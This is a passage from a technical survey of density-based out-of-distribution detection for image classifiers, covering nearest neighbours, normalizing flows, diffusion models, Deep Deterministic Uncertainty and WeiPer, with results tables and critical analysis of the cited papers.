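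The drawback is storage. The ImageNet-1k features of a ResNet-50 are more than a million vectors of 2,048 numbers, which take up about 10 GB at four bytes per number. The Mahalanobis detector stores 1,000 means and one covariance matrix, about 25 MB. But most of the stored vectors are unnecessary. A random 1% of them, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10, gave an average FPR95 of 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set. This is consistent with the density formula, since k/n stays the same and r should therefore stay about the same too.

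Speed was not a problem in these experiments. With a fast search library, the full detector took 10.3 milliseconds per image, including the classifier, compared with 7.0 for MSP and 35.8 for the Mahalanobis detector. With the 1% sample, it was as fast as MSP.

### Contrastive training

Supervised contrastive training pulls the normalized features of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. The neighbour detector relies on the distances between these features, so it should benefit. Sun and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet-1k with one trained with cross-entropy. The table gives FPR95 in percent. SUN and Places are datasets of scene images.

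| Training and detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, energy score | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 |
| Cross-entropy, nearest neighbours | 59.77 | 68.88 | 78.15 | 10.90 | 54.68 |
| Contrastive, Mahalanobis | 57.16 | 78.23 | 81.19 | 36.37 | 63.24 |
| Contrastive, nearest neighbours | 30.18 | 48.99 | 59.15 | 15.55 | 38.47 |

On the cross-entropy network, nearest neighbours have a better average than the energy score only because of Textures. They do worse on each of the other three sets, and on Places they also do worse than MSP (73.99%). With contrastive training, they improve greatly on the natural and scene images and get slightly worse on Textures.

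The same change lowered the average FPR95 of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 29.2% to 11.1%. Part of these gains may come from longer training, because the contrastive CIFAR-10 network trained for 500 epochs and the other for 100. The contrastive networks were also more accurate. A developer who has to retrain the classifier loses the main convenience of a post-hoc method.

### The dimensionality problem

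Beyer and colleagues proved in 1999 that, under certain conditions, as the number of dimensions grows, the difference between the distances from a query point to the nearest and farthest of n random points becomes negligible compared with the distance to the nearest. If every training image is about equally far from a test image, the distance to the k-th neighbour carries little information.

Ghosal and colleagues illustrate this with 50,000 points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 in 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube that contains ten of them on average has sides of length s, where s²⁰⁴⁸ = 10/50,000. This gives s = 0.9958, so the neighbourhood is nearly as wide as the whole space. In 9 dimensions, the same calculation gives 0.39.

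Their theorem concerns the gap between the average density in the ID region and in the low-density region outside it. If Δ is the true gap, the gap that the neighbour estimate finds is at least

Δ − O((k/n)^(1/K) + k^(−1/2))

For a DenseNet with 342 features, k = 200 and n = 50,000, the first error term is 0.98, and halving it would take about 10¹⁰³ times as many training images. With 9 features, the term is 0.54, and halving it would take 512 times as many. The guarantee is therefore practically vacuous for the DenseNet, but it is only a lower bound, so it doesn't imply that the detector will fail.

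Nearest neighbours work because real features form clusters instead of filling their space evenly. Within a cluster, features may vary in far fewer than K directions. The relevant exponent in the density formula is then the local intrinsic dimension, which Janiak and colleagues measured. This dimension doesn't affect the ranking as long as it is about the same everywhere, but if it differs between regions, equal distances no longer mean equal densities, and the detector cannot correct for that.

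To reduce the problem, Ghosal and colleagues changed how the network trains. Their method, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, computes the logit of class i by summing the s largest products wᵢⱼzⱼ, instead of all K, and adding the bias. Each class then has to rely on a few features for each image. After training, the detector measures the distance to the k-th neighbour as usual.

On CIFAR-100, this lowered the DenseNet's average FPR95 from 47.2% to 31.3% and raised its accuracy from 75.1% to 75.6%. The reduction in FPR95 was smaller on a ResNet-50, from 53.1% to 46.0%. The best setting kept about 85 of the DenseNet's 342 features (25%) and about 102 of the ResNet-50's 2,048 (5%), so the useful number may depend more on the task than on the size of the network. Keeping only 5% of the DenseNet's features worsened the results, presumably because it discarded features that distinguish ID from OOD images.

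The choice of which features the network keeps also matters. Choosing them at random gave an FPR95 of 42.2%, and choosing the least relevant gave 64.0%. These experiments support the training method more than the theorem behind it, because the detector still computes distances between complete normalized vectors. Training changes how the features occupy the K dimensions without reducing K.

### COMBOOD: neighbours and Mahalanobis distances together

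*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines a neighbour distance with a Mahalanobis distance computed from different features. For the Mahalanobis distance, it records an image's largest and smallest values before each activation layer, which gives far fewer numbers than the penultimate features. It transforms these extremes to make their distribution more symmetric, standardizes them, and fits a single Gaussian to all the training images. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix stabilizes its inverse.

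If E is the resulting squared Mahalanobis distance and r the usual neighbour distance in the normalized penultimate features, the score is, up to a constant,

−√K log r − ½E

The extremes contain information from every layer and restore some of the magnitude information that normalization removes. Rajasekaran and colleagues add the two terms without weights so that users don't have to choose any, but the factor √K acts as a weight. The density formula for normalized features would give −(K − 1) log r. For a ResNet-18, where K = 512, COMBOOD therefore reduces the neighbour term from 511 log r to 22.6 log r. With the full factor, the extremes would hardly affect the ranking.

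Their AUROCs on the OpenOOD ResNet-18 networks, in percent, are as follows.

| OOD images | CIFAR-10: neighbours | CIFAR-10: COMBOOD | CIFAR-100: neighbours | CIFAR-100: COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD average | 90.64 | 91.13 | 80.18 | 78.76 |
| MNIST | 94.26 | 91.28 | 82.36 | 77.74 |
| SVHN | 92.67 | 99.06 | 84.15 | 97.69 |
| Textures | 93.16 | 95.98 | 83.66 | 90.19 |
| Places365 | 91.77 | 92.27 | 79.43 | 77.85 |

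COMBOOD raises the far-OOD average by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 points on CIFAR-100. Without SVHN, both gains shrink to about 0.1 points, because losses on MNIST cancel most of the gains on the other datasets. With the CIFAR-100 network, the Mahalanobis term alone reached 98.8% on SVHN but only 60.4% on MNIST, so it detects some kinds of unfamiliar images extremely well and barely detects others. Plain nearest neighbours still do better than COMBOOD on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, where the classes are hardest to separate.

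Rajasekaran and colleagues tested on ImageNet-1k with the OOD sets from the first version of OpenOOD and found gains of about half a point for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. They list their fixed way of combining the two terms as a limitation and plan to learn the combination from data.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a neural network f that turns a feature vector z into another vector u = f(z) of the same length, in such a way that every u comes from exactly one z. Training adjusts f so that the vectors u of the training images follow a standard Gaussian, whose density q is known. The density of the original features then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

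p(z) = q(f(z)) · |det ∂f/∂z|

The determinant measures how much f stretches volume near z. Suppose one-dimensional features follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Then f(z) = z/2 turns them into a standard Gaussian. At z = 2, f(z) = 1 and q(1) = 0.242. Since f halves all lengths, p(2) = 0.242 × 0.5 = 0.121. When f squeezes a region, it packs the same probability into less space, so the original density was lower.

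The Mahalanobis distance to a single overall Gaussian is the simplest case. If f subtracts the mean and multiplies by S₀^(−1/2), the determinant is constant and log p(z) equals −½D₀(z) plus a constant. Practical flows add nonlinear steps that can bend this one Gaussian into clusters of various shapes. A common kind of step splits the vector into halves a and b, leaves a unchanged, and replaces b with

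b · exp(g(a)) + h(a)

where g and h are ordinary neural networks and the multiplication is entry by entry. Anyone who knows a can compute g(a) and h(a) and undo the step, and the logarithm of the determinant is simply the sum of the entries of g(a). The next step mixes the entries, so that the other ones change too.

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, trained such flows on the normalized penultimate features of frozen classifiers. They used the existing Glow design with ten blocks and trained it for one epoch without class labels or OOD images. Feature vectors sampled from the CIFAR-10 flow and plotted in two dimensions fell into the same ten clusters as the real ones.

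The next table shows their AUROCs, in percent, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. ReAct computes the energy score after clipping unusually large activations. The last row comes from Sun and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 with different weights but the same four sources of OOD images.

| Detector | Textures | iNaturalist | SUN | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.49 | 88.39 | 81.64 | 80.53 |
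| ReAct | 90.44 | 96.43 | 94.42 | 91.93 |
| Flow | 98.20 | 81.75 | 78.61 | 72.46 |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.42 | 85.89 | 80.08 | 74.10 |

The flow scored 98.2% on Textures, 7.8 points above ReAct, but did worse than MSP on the other three sets. Cook and colleagues label only Textures as far-OOD. OpenOOD v1.5 also counts iNaturalist as far-OOD, so by that standard the flow did worse than MSP on a far-OOD set too. With a Swin-T, the flow beat MSP on every set but Places. On CIFAR-10, it scored 96.1% against SVHN and 85.9% against CIFAR-100, where the energy score reached 88.4%.

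Nearest neighbours have almost the same strengths and weaknesses as the flow, although the two methods estimate density in different ways. The poor results on plants, animals and scenes are therefore probably due to where the ResNet-50 places those images in feature space, which a better density estimator would not change.

An experiment with 80 ImageNet classifiers also suggests that detection depends on the features. The flow's AUROC on Textures rose with the average cosine similarity between features of images in the same class (a correlation of 0.72) and fell as the features spread over more of the sphere (−0.68). Classifiers with more widely spread features also tended to be more accurate (0.50), so a developer who picks the most accurate network may get a worse detector.

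### Why longer training made the flow worse

Training a flow for longer improves its fit to the training features but can make it a worse detector. On CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD set, the AUROC fell from 96.1% after the first epoch to 84.4% after 1,000. The estimated density of the OOD images rose along with that of the ID images. Cook and colleagues also found that the densities of training and validation images drifted apart as the flow overfitted. Overfitting can't fully explain the drop in AUROC, though, because the AUROC peaked long before the loss on validation images began to rise.

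Normalization may have contributed. Vectors of length 1 lie on a sphere, which has no volume in the full K-dimensional space, so they don't have a finite density there. The flow can raise the likelihood of every normalized vector by stretching space more and more in the direction away from the origin. This would explain why the density of OOD images keeps rising, though an equal rise for all images would leave the AUROC unchanged. However, results without normalization were much worse on CIFAR-10 (57.7% against CIFAR-100) and on the ResNet-50.

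The best stopping point differed between OOD sets, flow designs and classifiers. A developer can't find it from ID images alone, and the single epoch is a fixed compromise. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) applies flows to the frozen features of medical image classifiers. It instead reports choosing the flow with the highest validation AUROC, using one type of brain scan as ID and another as OOD. This selection needs OOD images, even though the flow never trains on them.

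A more accurate flow didn't reliably help either. Residual Flow, a stronger density estimator than Glow, scored 96.9% on SVHN and 80.3% on CIFAR-100, while Glow scored 97.0% and 85.9%. RealNVP, an older and simpler design, scored best on CIFAR-100, at 86.3%.

### Diffusion models on features

Diffusion models, best known as image generators, can also estimate density. During training, they learn to remove noise from data at many noise levels. The trained model defines a smooth path that carries each feature vector z(0) to a vector z(1) of nearly pure noise. Since the path is reversible, it works like a flow with infinitely many small steps, and the determinant becomes an integral:

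log p₀(z(0)) = log p₁(z(1)) + ∫₀¹ ∇·v(z(t), t) dt

Here v is the velocity along the path, and its divergence ∇·v is the rate at which nearby volume expands.

In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on CIFAR-10 pixels. It gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, as Nalisnick and colleagues had found with older generative models. When Ding and colleagues trained it on the penultimate-layer features of a ResNet-18 instead, the likelihoods separated the two datasets much better.

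Their larger experiments used ImageNet-1k and three encoders trained on unlabelled images: MAE, DINO and DINOv2. These encoders produce no class scores, so MSP and the energy score cannot be computed. The comparison includes Residual, which measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main principal components. The figures are AUROCs in percent, averaged over four OOD sets.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion model |
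|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 66.56 | 65.48 | 63.76 |
| DINO | 87.31 | 90.02 | 87.18 |
| DINOv2 | 93.10 | 92.19 | 93.16 |

The choice of encoder changes the AUROC by more than 25 points, and the choice of detector by less than three. With MAE, all three detectors scored below 50% on iNaturalist, so they tended to rank its images as more familiar than those of ImageNet. On DINO and DINOv2, the diffusion model is about as good as nearest neighbours, which need no training. The diffusion model's main practical advantage is that it doesn't have to store the training features. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and the model then scored 1,500 feature vectors per second.

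It also trained for 200 epochs, so Cook and colleagues' advice to stop after one may not apply to every kind of density model. A second version estimates the density within the class that a supervised classifier predicts. Ding and colleagues report that it outperforms most of the leading detectors they compared.

### Density depends on the coordinates

All these methods try to estimate p(z) accurately. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect estimate would not be enough. Their starting point is that an image is equally familiar or unfamiliar however we choose to describe it. If a continuous, invertible function f replaces z with f(z), no information is lost, so with unlimited data a sound detector should flag the same images as before. Density does not behave this way, because the density of f(z) is

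p(z) / |det ∂f/∂z|

and the determinant can vary from point to point.

If a feature z follows a standard Gaussian, its density is 0.399 at z = 0 and 0.00013 at z = 4, about 3,000 times lower, so a detector would flag the second point. Replacing z with Φ(z), the probability that a random value from the same Gaussian is below z, moves the two points to 0.5 and 0.99997. The density in the new coordinate is the old density divided by the slope of Φ. That slope is the Gaussian density itself, so the new density is exactly 1 everywhere, and a density threshold can't distinguish any of the points.

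The same construction works in K dimensions if each feature passes through its conditional distribution function given the features before it. Le Lan and Dinh prove the stronger result that a suitable f can give the points any ranking, including the reverse of the original one. Typicality tests, which accept images whose log-density is close to the average, also fail in the uniform coordinates. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an analytic example in which a change of variables makes a search for low-density points fail.

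Rescaling feature vectors, a common step in feature-based detection, has a similar effect to these functions. Janiak and colleagues divide z by ‖z‖^β, which is invertible for any β other than 1 and multiplies the density by ‖z‖^(βK), apart from a constant. With K = 512 and β = 0.5, the density at a feature vector 10% longer than another increases by a factor of about 40 billion relative to the density at the shorter one. Choosing β is therefore a substantial assumption about which images count as unusual, even though no β below 1 adds or removes information.

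Density can still be useful in a fixed feature space despite this objection. The ideal test uses the ratio of p(z) to the density p_out(z) of OOD images, which is the same in any coordinates because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Since p(z) alone gives the same ranking as this ratio if p_out is constant, using it in a chosen set of coordinates amounts to assuming that OOD images are spread evenly in them. Sun and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in their proof, and the relative Mahalanobis distance replaces the uniform density with a broad Gaussian.

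No number of ID images can show whether the guess is right. Le Lan and Dinh's comparison with classification fails here because labels determine how a classifier should treat each region in any coordinates, whereas an OOD detector has no labels for unfamiliar images. Any detector trained only on ID data therefore has to rely on a choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh accept that pretrained features can supply useful prior knowledge, and ask researchers to state such assumptions explicitly.

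A trained classifier restricts the coordinates to some extent because its last layer is linear. A linear change of features multiplies the density by the same constant everywhere, which preserves the ranking by true density. It may not preserve the ranking by distance to the k-th neighbour, since stretching one feature can change which training images are nearest. But the logits depend on at most C directions. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, at least 502 of the 512 dimensions could be transformed nonlinearly without changing any logit, and the density of the transformed features could rank the same images quite differently.

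## Training the network for density: Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

The detectors described so far use whatever features the trained classifier produces. If the network gives an OOD image the same features as an ID image, no density estimate can separate the two, because every score is a function of z alone. Researchers call this feature collapse. It differs from neural collapse, in which training images of one class end up with the same features, and either can happen without the other.

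Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) trains a network in a way that reduces feature collapse, then fits a Gaussian to each class. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) proposed it as an alternative that requires less computation than ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose disagreement reveals unfamiliar images.

### How a network discards the evidence

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Class A is centred at (2, 0) and class B at (−2, 0), both with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. The label depends only on x₁, so a network can classify almost perfectly with the single feature z = x₁. The input (2, 10) is 20 standard deviations from the centre of class A, but its feature is z = 2, exactly the class mean, so it would be classed as in-distribution even with a perfect estimate of p(z). Cross-entropy training doesn't encourage the network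 to keep x₂, because x₂ doesn't help predict the label.

Mukhoti and colleagues found a similar failure in small, fully connected networks trained on Two Moons, a toy dataset of 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents. In an ordinary network, the feature density did not follow the crescents. In a network trained for DDU, it was high on the crescents and low elsewhere. The entropy of the softmax probabilities, even when averaged over three networks, was high only along the boundary between the classes, so it would have failed to detect a point far from all the data on either side.

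### Residual connections and spectral normalization

To avoid feature collapse, the network should roughly preserve distances between inputs. For any two inputs x and x′ with features z and z′, the ideal condition is

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖z − z′‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

with a greater than zero. The lower bound makes different inputs have different features, which rules out the toy failure. The upper bound prevents tiny changes in an image from moving its features a long way.

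A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output, so the block computes x + g(x). Spectral normalization limits how much g can stretch differences between inputs. It rescales any weight matrix whose largest singular value (the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector) exceeds a chosen limit. If g as a whole stretches differences by at most a factor of c, the triangle inequality shows that the block scales them by a factor between a = 1 − c and b = 1 + c.

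In the toy example, a block could erase x₂ only with g(x) = (0, −x₂), which requires c = 1. If c is 0.9, a linear g can at most shrink x₂ to a tenth of its size. The OOD input then lies 1 unit from the class centre instead of 10, and the class's standard deviation in that direction also shrinks, from 0.5 to 0.05. The input is therefore still 20 standard deviations away, so a Gaussian fitted to the features would flag it.

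This guarantee does not carry over to the real networks. Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to set the limit c to 3 for one experiment, but the lower bound is negative whenever c is above 1, so it rules nothing out. Any continuous function from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features must also give some different images the same features. The theory explains why the training changes might help, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

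Mukhoti and colleagues also made two small changes to the ResNet design. A standard ResNet's shortcut uses only one pixel from each 2 × 2 patch when halving the image's resolution, so they averaged all four instead. They also replaced the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that multiplies them by 0.01. DDU's changes to the network require training a new classifier, so it is not a post-hoc method, although fitting the Gaussians takes only one pass through the training images.

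### Density for unfamiliar images, entropy for ambiguous ones

DDU estimates the density with one Gaussian per class. Unlike the detector of Lee and colleagues, it gives each class i its own covariance matrix Sᵢ. If πᵢ is the share of training images in class i and N is the Gaussian density,

p(z) = Σᵢ πᵢ N(z; μᵢ, Sᵢ)

The logarithm of each term contains −½ log|Sᵢ|. This value is the same for every class when they share a covariance, but here each class has its own, so it lowers the density of widely spread classes. With one feature, a class with a standard deviation of 2 has a quarter of the peak density of a class with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ranking images by the smallest Mahalanobis distance would not reflect this difference.

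A low density marks an image as OOD. If the density is high, DDU also computes the entropy of the softmax probabilities,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is high when several classes are plausible, as for a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. The literature calls this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, and more training data won't remove it. Uncertainty from a lack of similar training data is epistemic.

Entropy cannot do both jobs, as a case with two networks and two classes shows. For an ambiguous digit, both networks give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. For an unfamiliar image, one network gives 1 and 0 and the other gives 0 and 1. The averaged probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so their entropy is the same. What differs is the disagreement between the networks:

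entropy of the average = disagreement + average entropy of the networks

For the unfamiliar image, the disagreement accounts for the whole sum, so each network has zero entropy and looks certain. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the ensemble's averaged prediction has about the same entropy for two images, but the networks disagree more about the first, then at least some of them must have lower entropy for the first image than for the second. A single network's entropy is therefore unreliable for the images where ensembles disagree most.

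The Gaussians are a poor substitute for softmax. On CIFAR-10, class probabilities computed from them with Bayes' rule were almost as accurate as softmax (95.86% against 95.98%), but their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 4.13%, compared with 2.29% for softmax.

### The ambiguous-digit test

The weakness of entropy is hard to see on standard test sets because they contain few ambiguous images. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore built Dirty-MNIST, whose 120,000 training images are half ordinary MNIST digits and half blends of two digits. They made each blend with a generative model and drew its labels from the predictions of an ensemble, so the same image could appear with different labels. The OOD images came from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing.

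| Network | Softmax entropy, AUROC (%) | Feature density, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, an early convolutional network | 84.23 | 71.41 |
| VGG-16, without residual connections | 84.04 | 89.01 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 83.01 | 99.91 |

Entropy did about equally badly on all three networks because many clothing pictures had the same entropy as the blended digits. Density separated the two sets almost perfectly on the ResNet-18, so hardly any clothing features can have landed on those of digits. Overlapping densities on the other networks are weaker evidence of feature collapse, as Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge, because different feature vectors can have the same density. The three networks also differ in many ways, so this test can't isolate the effect of DDU's training changes.

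Active learning provides a second test of whether density measures a lack of training data. Training starts with a few labelled images and repeatedly adds labels for the images with the highest uncertainty. On MNIST, a network reached 90% accuracy with 160 labelled images when selection used density and 245 when it used entropy. In a harder version, the pool held 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 blends. Selection by density led to 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while selection by entropy, which favours the blends, never led to more than about 50%.

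### Comparison with ensembles

The conference version of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) compared DDU with ensembles of five networks. SNGP, an earlier method, also uses spectral normalization but replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The AUROCs below are percentages averaged over 25 runs with a Wide ResNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet |
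|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 | 77.42 | 81.53 |
| SNGP | 94.00 | 91.13 | 89.97 | 85.71 | 78.85 |
| DDU | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 | 87.53 | 83.13 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 | 79.54 | 82.95 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 97.18 | 91.33 | 90.90 | 77.00 | 82.82 |

The first dataset in each pair is ID. DDU matches or beats the ensemble in most columns with a fifth of the networks, although the ensemble classifies CIFAR-100 more accurately, at 82.8% against 81.0%. Density explains little of DDU's large lead on CIFAR-100 versus SVHN. Softmax entropy alone reached 85.37% on the network with spectral normalization, compared with the ensemble's 79.54%, and density added only about two points. The ensemble consisted of ordinary networks, so the comparison would have been fairer if Mukhoti and colleagues had trained them with spectral normalization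 too.

DDU was also faster in segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel. It took 264 milliseconds per image, compared with 876 for an ensemble of three networks, and its uncertainty estimates scored better on all three measures that Mukhoti and colleagues used.

### Which training change matters

The earlier version of the paper reports how feature density performs when spectral normalization or residual connections are missing. The figures are AUROCs in percent, again averaged over 25 runs.

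| Network | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 96.08 | 90.94 | 87.54 | 78.13 |
| Wide ResNet, spectral normalization | 97.86 | 91.34 | 87.53 | 83.13 |
| VGG-16 | 89.25 | 86.55 | 75.65 | 74.32 |
| VGG-16, spectral normalization | 89.62 | 86.37 | 75.99 | 74.06 |

Spectral normalization made almost no difference to the VGG-16. This fits the theory, because without residual connections, the normalization limits how much a layer can stretch distances but doesn't stop it from erasing a direction. On the Wide ResNet, it improved results slightly on CIFAR-10 and by five points on CIFAR-100 versus Tiny ImageNet, where density without it had done worse than softmax entropy.

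Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that residual connections matter more than spectral normalization. The gap between the two networks is larger than the effect of spectral normalization, but the VGG-16 is also less accurate, by more than two points on CIFAR-10 and nearly seven on CIFAR-100. It is therefore better to compare density with softmax entropy within each network. On CIFAR-10, density improved on entropy by 3.5 to 4.1 points for the plain VGG-16 and only about 1.6 to 2.2 for the plain Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-100, density did slightly worse than entropy on the VGG-16. Residual connections may therefore be important for harder tasks, but density can be useful without them.

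### The cost of a covariance matrix per class

A covariance matrix estimated from n images has a rank of at most n − 1, so it has no inverse unless n is larger than K. Even above that limit, it fits the training images more closely than new ones. For Gaussian features, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance of a new ID image is larger than its true value by a factor of about

(n − 1)/(n − K − 2)

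With K = 512, this gives the 11% inflation noted earlier for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, but the factor rises to 1.7 with 1,200 images per class and 7 with 600. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that about 1% of training images have densities below it. New ID images would fall below this threshold more often, which is another reason to set it on held-out images.

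The density estimate can take extreme values when the training set is small. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on parts of Dirty-MNIST and averaged the log-density of the test images. The average was −2.7 × 10¹⁴ with 1% of the data, or about 120 images per class, and −1,279 with 10%. A change of eleven orders of magnitude probably has a numerical cause, although they interpret it as a sign that more data makes the test images more familiar. A covariance matrix estimated from 120 images has no variance in at least 393 of 512 directions. To invert it, an implementation has to use some small number as the variance in those directions, and dividing an ordinary deviation by a tiny variance gives an enormous distance. The extreme values did not appear on CIFAR-10 with 500 images per class, almost as many as there are features.

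Density values can rank images usefully even when the values themselves are meaningless. DDU worked well on CIFAR-100, although the Wide ResNet has 640 features and the dataset has only 500 training images per class, so all 100 covariance matrices lack full rank. The score then mainly measures how far an image's features lie outside the span of each class's training features. The features of ID test images also lie outside these spans, but those of OOD images may lie further away.

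ImageNet-1k is harder because it has only about 1,200 images per class, so each class's features have no variance in at least 849 of the 2,048 directions in a ResNet-50's feature space. Storing a thousand covariance matrices of this size also takes about 17 GB at four bytes per number, or half that if the software exploits their symmetry. Mukhoti and colleagues nevertheless tested DDU with ImageNet-O as the OOD set. Its creators chose images of classes outside ImageNet-1k that a ResNet-50 had labelled confidently.

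| Network | Softmax entropy | Energy score | DDU | Three networks, entropy | Three networks, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.42 | 55.76 | 71.29 | 60.30 | 62.43 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 52.71 | 57.13 | 73.12 | 60.45 | 64.81 |
| VGG-16 | 50.67 | 52.04 | 54.32 | 58.74 | 60.56 |

DDU clearly leads on the two ResNets, but an AUROC of 71% still means many errors. The 2021 version gave only 59.44% for a ResNet-50 with the same accuracy, so the result seems sensitive to how the experiment is run. Mukhoti and colleagues also report that separate covariance matrices beat a shared one on both ResNets and on CIFAR, except when SVHN was the OOD set.

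Müller and Hein are more pessimistic, writing that attempts to use Gaussian mixtures as post-hoc detectors at ImageNet scale have not succeeded so far. Both statements can be true, because DDU changes the training and its ImageNet results cover a single, unusual OOD set. For someone with a ready-made ImageNet classifier, the shared covariance is still the safer choice.

### The dispute over tighter clusters

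DDU's aim of preserving distances conflicts with neural collapse, because if all training photographs of dogs had identical features, the lower bound a would have to be zero. Yet several researchers have reported better detection after training networks to make classes more compact or better separated.

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) normalized the features to length 1 during training and again when scoring images. According to Müller and Hein, this improved performance on DDU's benchmark, and Haas and colleagues suspected that it did so by causing neural collapse early in training. *Beyond the Class Subspace* summarises their work in almost the opposite way, as evidence that nearly collapsed features harm detection and that normalization partly repairs the damage. The title of Haas and colleagues' paper, *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*,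 fits Müller and Hein's account better.

CIDER (Ming and colleagues, 2023) also trains normalized features. It uses a contrastive loss with a term that pushes the classes apart on the sphere, and it scores images by their distance to the nearest neighbours. Such training more than halved the average FPR95 of Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector on CIFAR-10, although longer training may have contributed to the improvement.

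*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) argues against tighter clusters after testing center loss, which adds to cross-entropy a penalty on the squared distance between each training image's features and the centre of its class. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without this penalty. The detector normalizes the features after training and computes a Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix. A small network then combines this distance with a cosine similarity and the softmax entropy. That network is trained on noise and 5,000 SVHN images, separate from the SVHN test images. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns are AUROCs.

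| Training | Accuracy | SVHN | 50 CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With center loss | 93.40 | 91.63 | 89.55 | 99.80 | 93.66 |
| Without center loss | 93.11 | 93.72 | 90.79 | 100.00 | 94.83 |

Center loss made the clusters much tighter, raising the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5, but it lowered the average AUROC by 1.17 points. This comparison uses one training run of each version. Ray repeated only the version with center loss, and over five runs its average ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If the version without center loss varies as much, two single runs could easily differ by 1.17 points by chance. The CIFAR-100 result is somewhat more reliable, since the standard deviation was only 0.39 points and the difference was 1.24 points.

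Ray offers two explanations: tight clusters leave less room between classes, and they make the covariance matrix harder to invert. The first is hard to reconcile with the reported ratio, which shows that the gaps grew relative to the clusters. Shrinking every cluster by the same factor wouldn't affect the Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance would shrink too. Any harm must come from a change in the clusters' shape, from the small constant that Ray adds to the covariance matrix, or from the other inputs to the final score. Ray also confuses an SVHN figure with a CIFAR-100 figure when discussing a separate ablation, so the paper needs an independent check.

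These findings are compatible because the methods differ in both training and scoring. Center loss only pulls each class inwards, and a network can partly satisfy it by shortening all feature vectors. Training on normalized features prevents this shortening, and CIDER also explicitly pushes classes apart. Nearest-neighbour scores don't use a covariance matrix, while Ray's final score depends on a network trained with OOD images. The evidence for separating classes is stronger than the evidence against compact ones, because the contrastive gains are far larger than the difference in Ray's results. It is still unclear whether compactness alone helps or hurts. An experiment could settle much of this by varying the weight of center loss over several runs and reporting the plain Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores for each.

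## Densities of logits and activations: WeiPer

A classifier for CIFAR-10 has hundreds of features but only ten logits, so a density is much easier to estimate over the logits than over the features. A density over the logits can also flag inputs that MSP and the energy score miss. In the earlier two-class example, the point z = 5 had the highest MSP and energy score, but its first logit is three standard deviations above its class average, so the density would flag it.

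The simplest way to use this idea is to fit a density to each class's logits. WeiPer, a detector by Granz and colleagues, instead computes many slightly altered logits for each image and examines their distribution.

### One flow per class

*Hiding In A Plain Sight* is an anonymous manuscript prepared for double-blind review. Komini and Girdzijauskas (2024) make the same claims about logits in a workshop paper with almost the same title, so they probably wrote the manuscript too.

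1. Train a classifier with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, and then freeze it.
2. Compute the logits ℓ of the training images and keep those of the images that the classifier labels correctly.
3. Train a small normalizing flow (a RealNVP) on the logits of each class i, which gives a density pᵢ(ℓ).
4. Score a new image by its highest log-density, maxᵢ log pᵢ(ℓ).

Flows are useful because the logits of a class may not follow a Gaussian, especially in small networks. Each flow learns only one cluster, so its design matters little. With Fashion-MNIST as the ID set and MNIST as the OOD set, 11 of 12 flow designs had an AUROC between 98.7% and 99.5%, and the other reached 96.2%. The flows also need little data. When they were trained on 1% of the images, or about 60 per class, both reported performance measures were above 92%.

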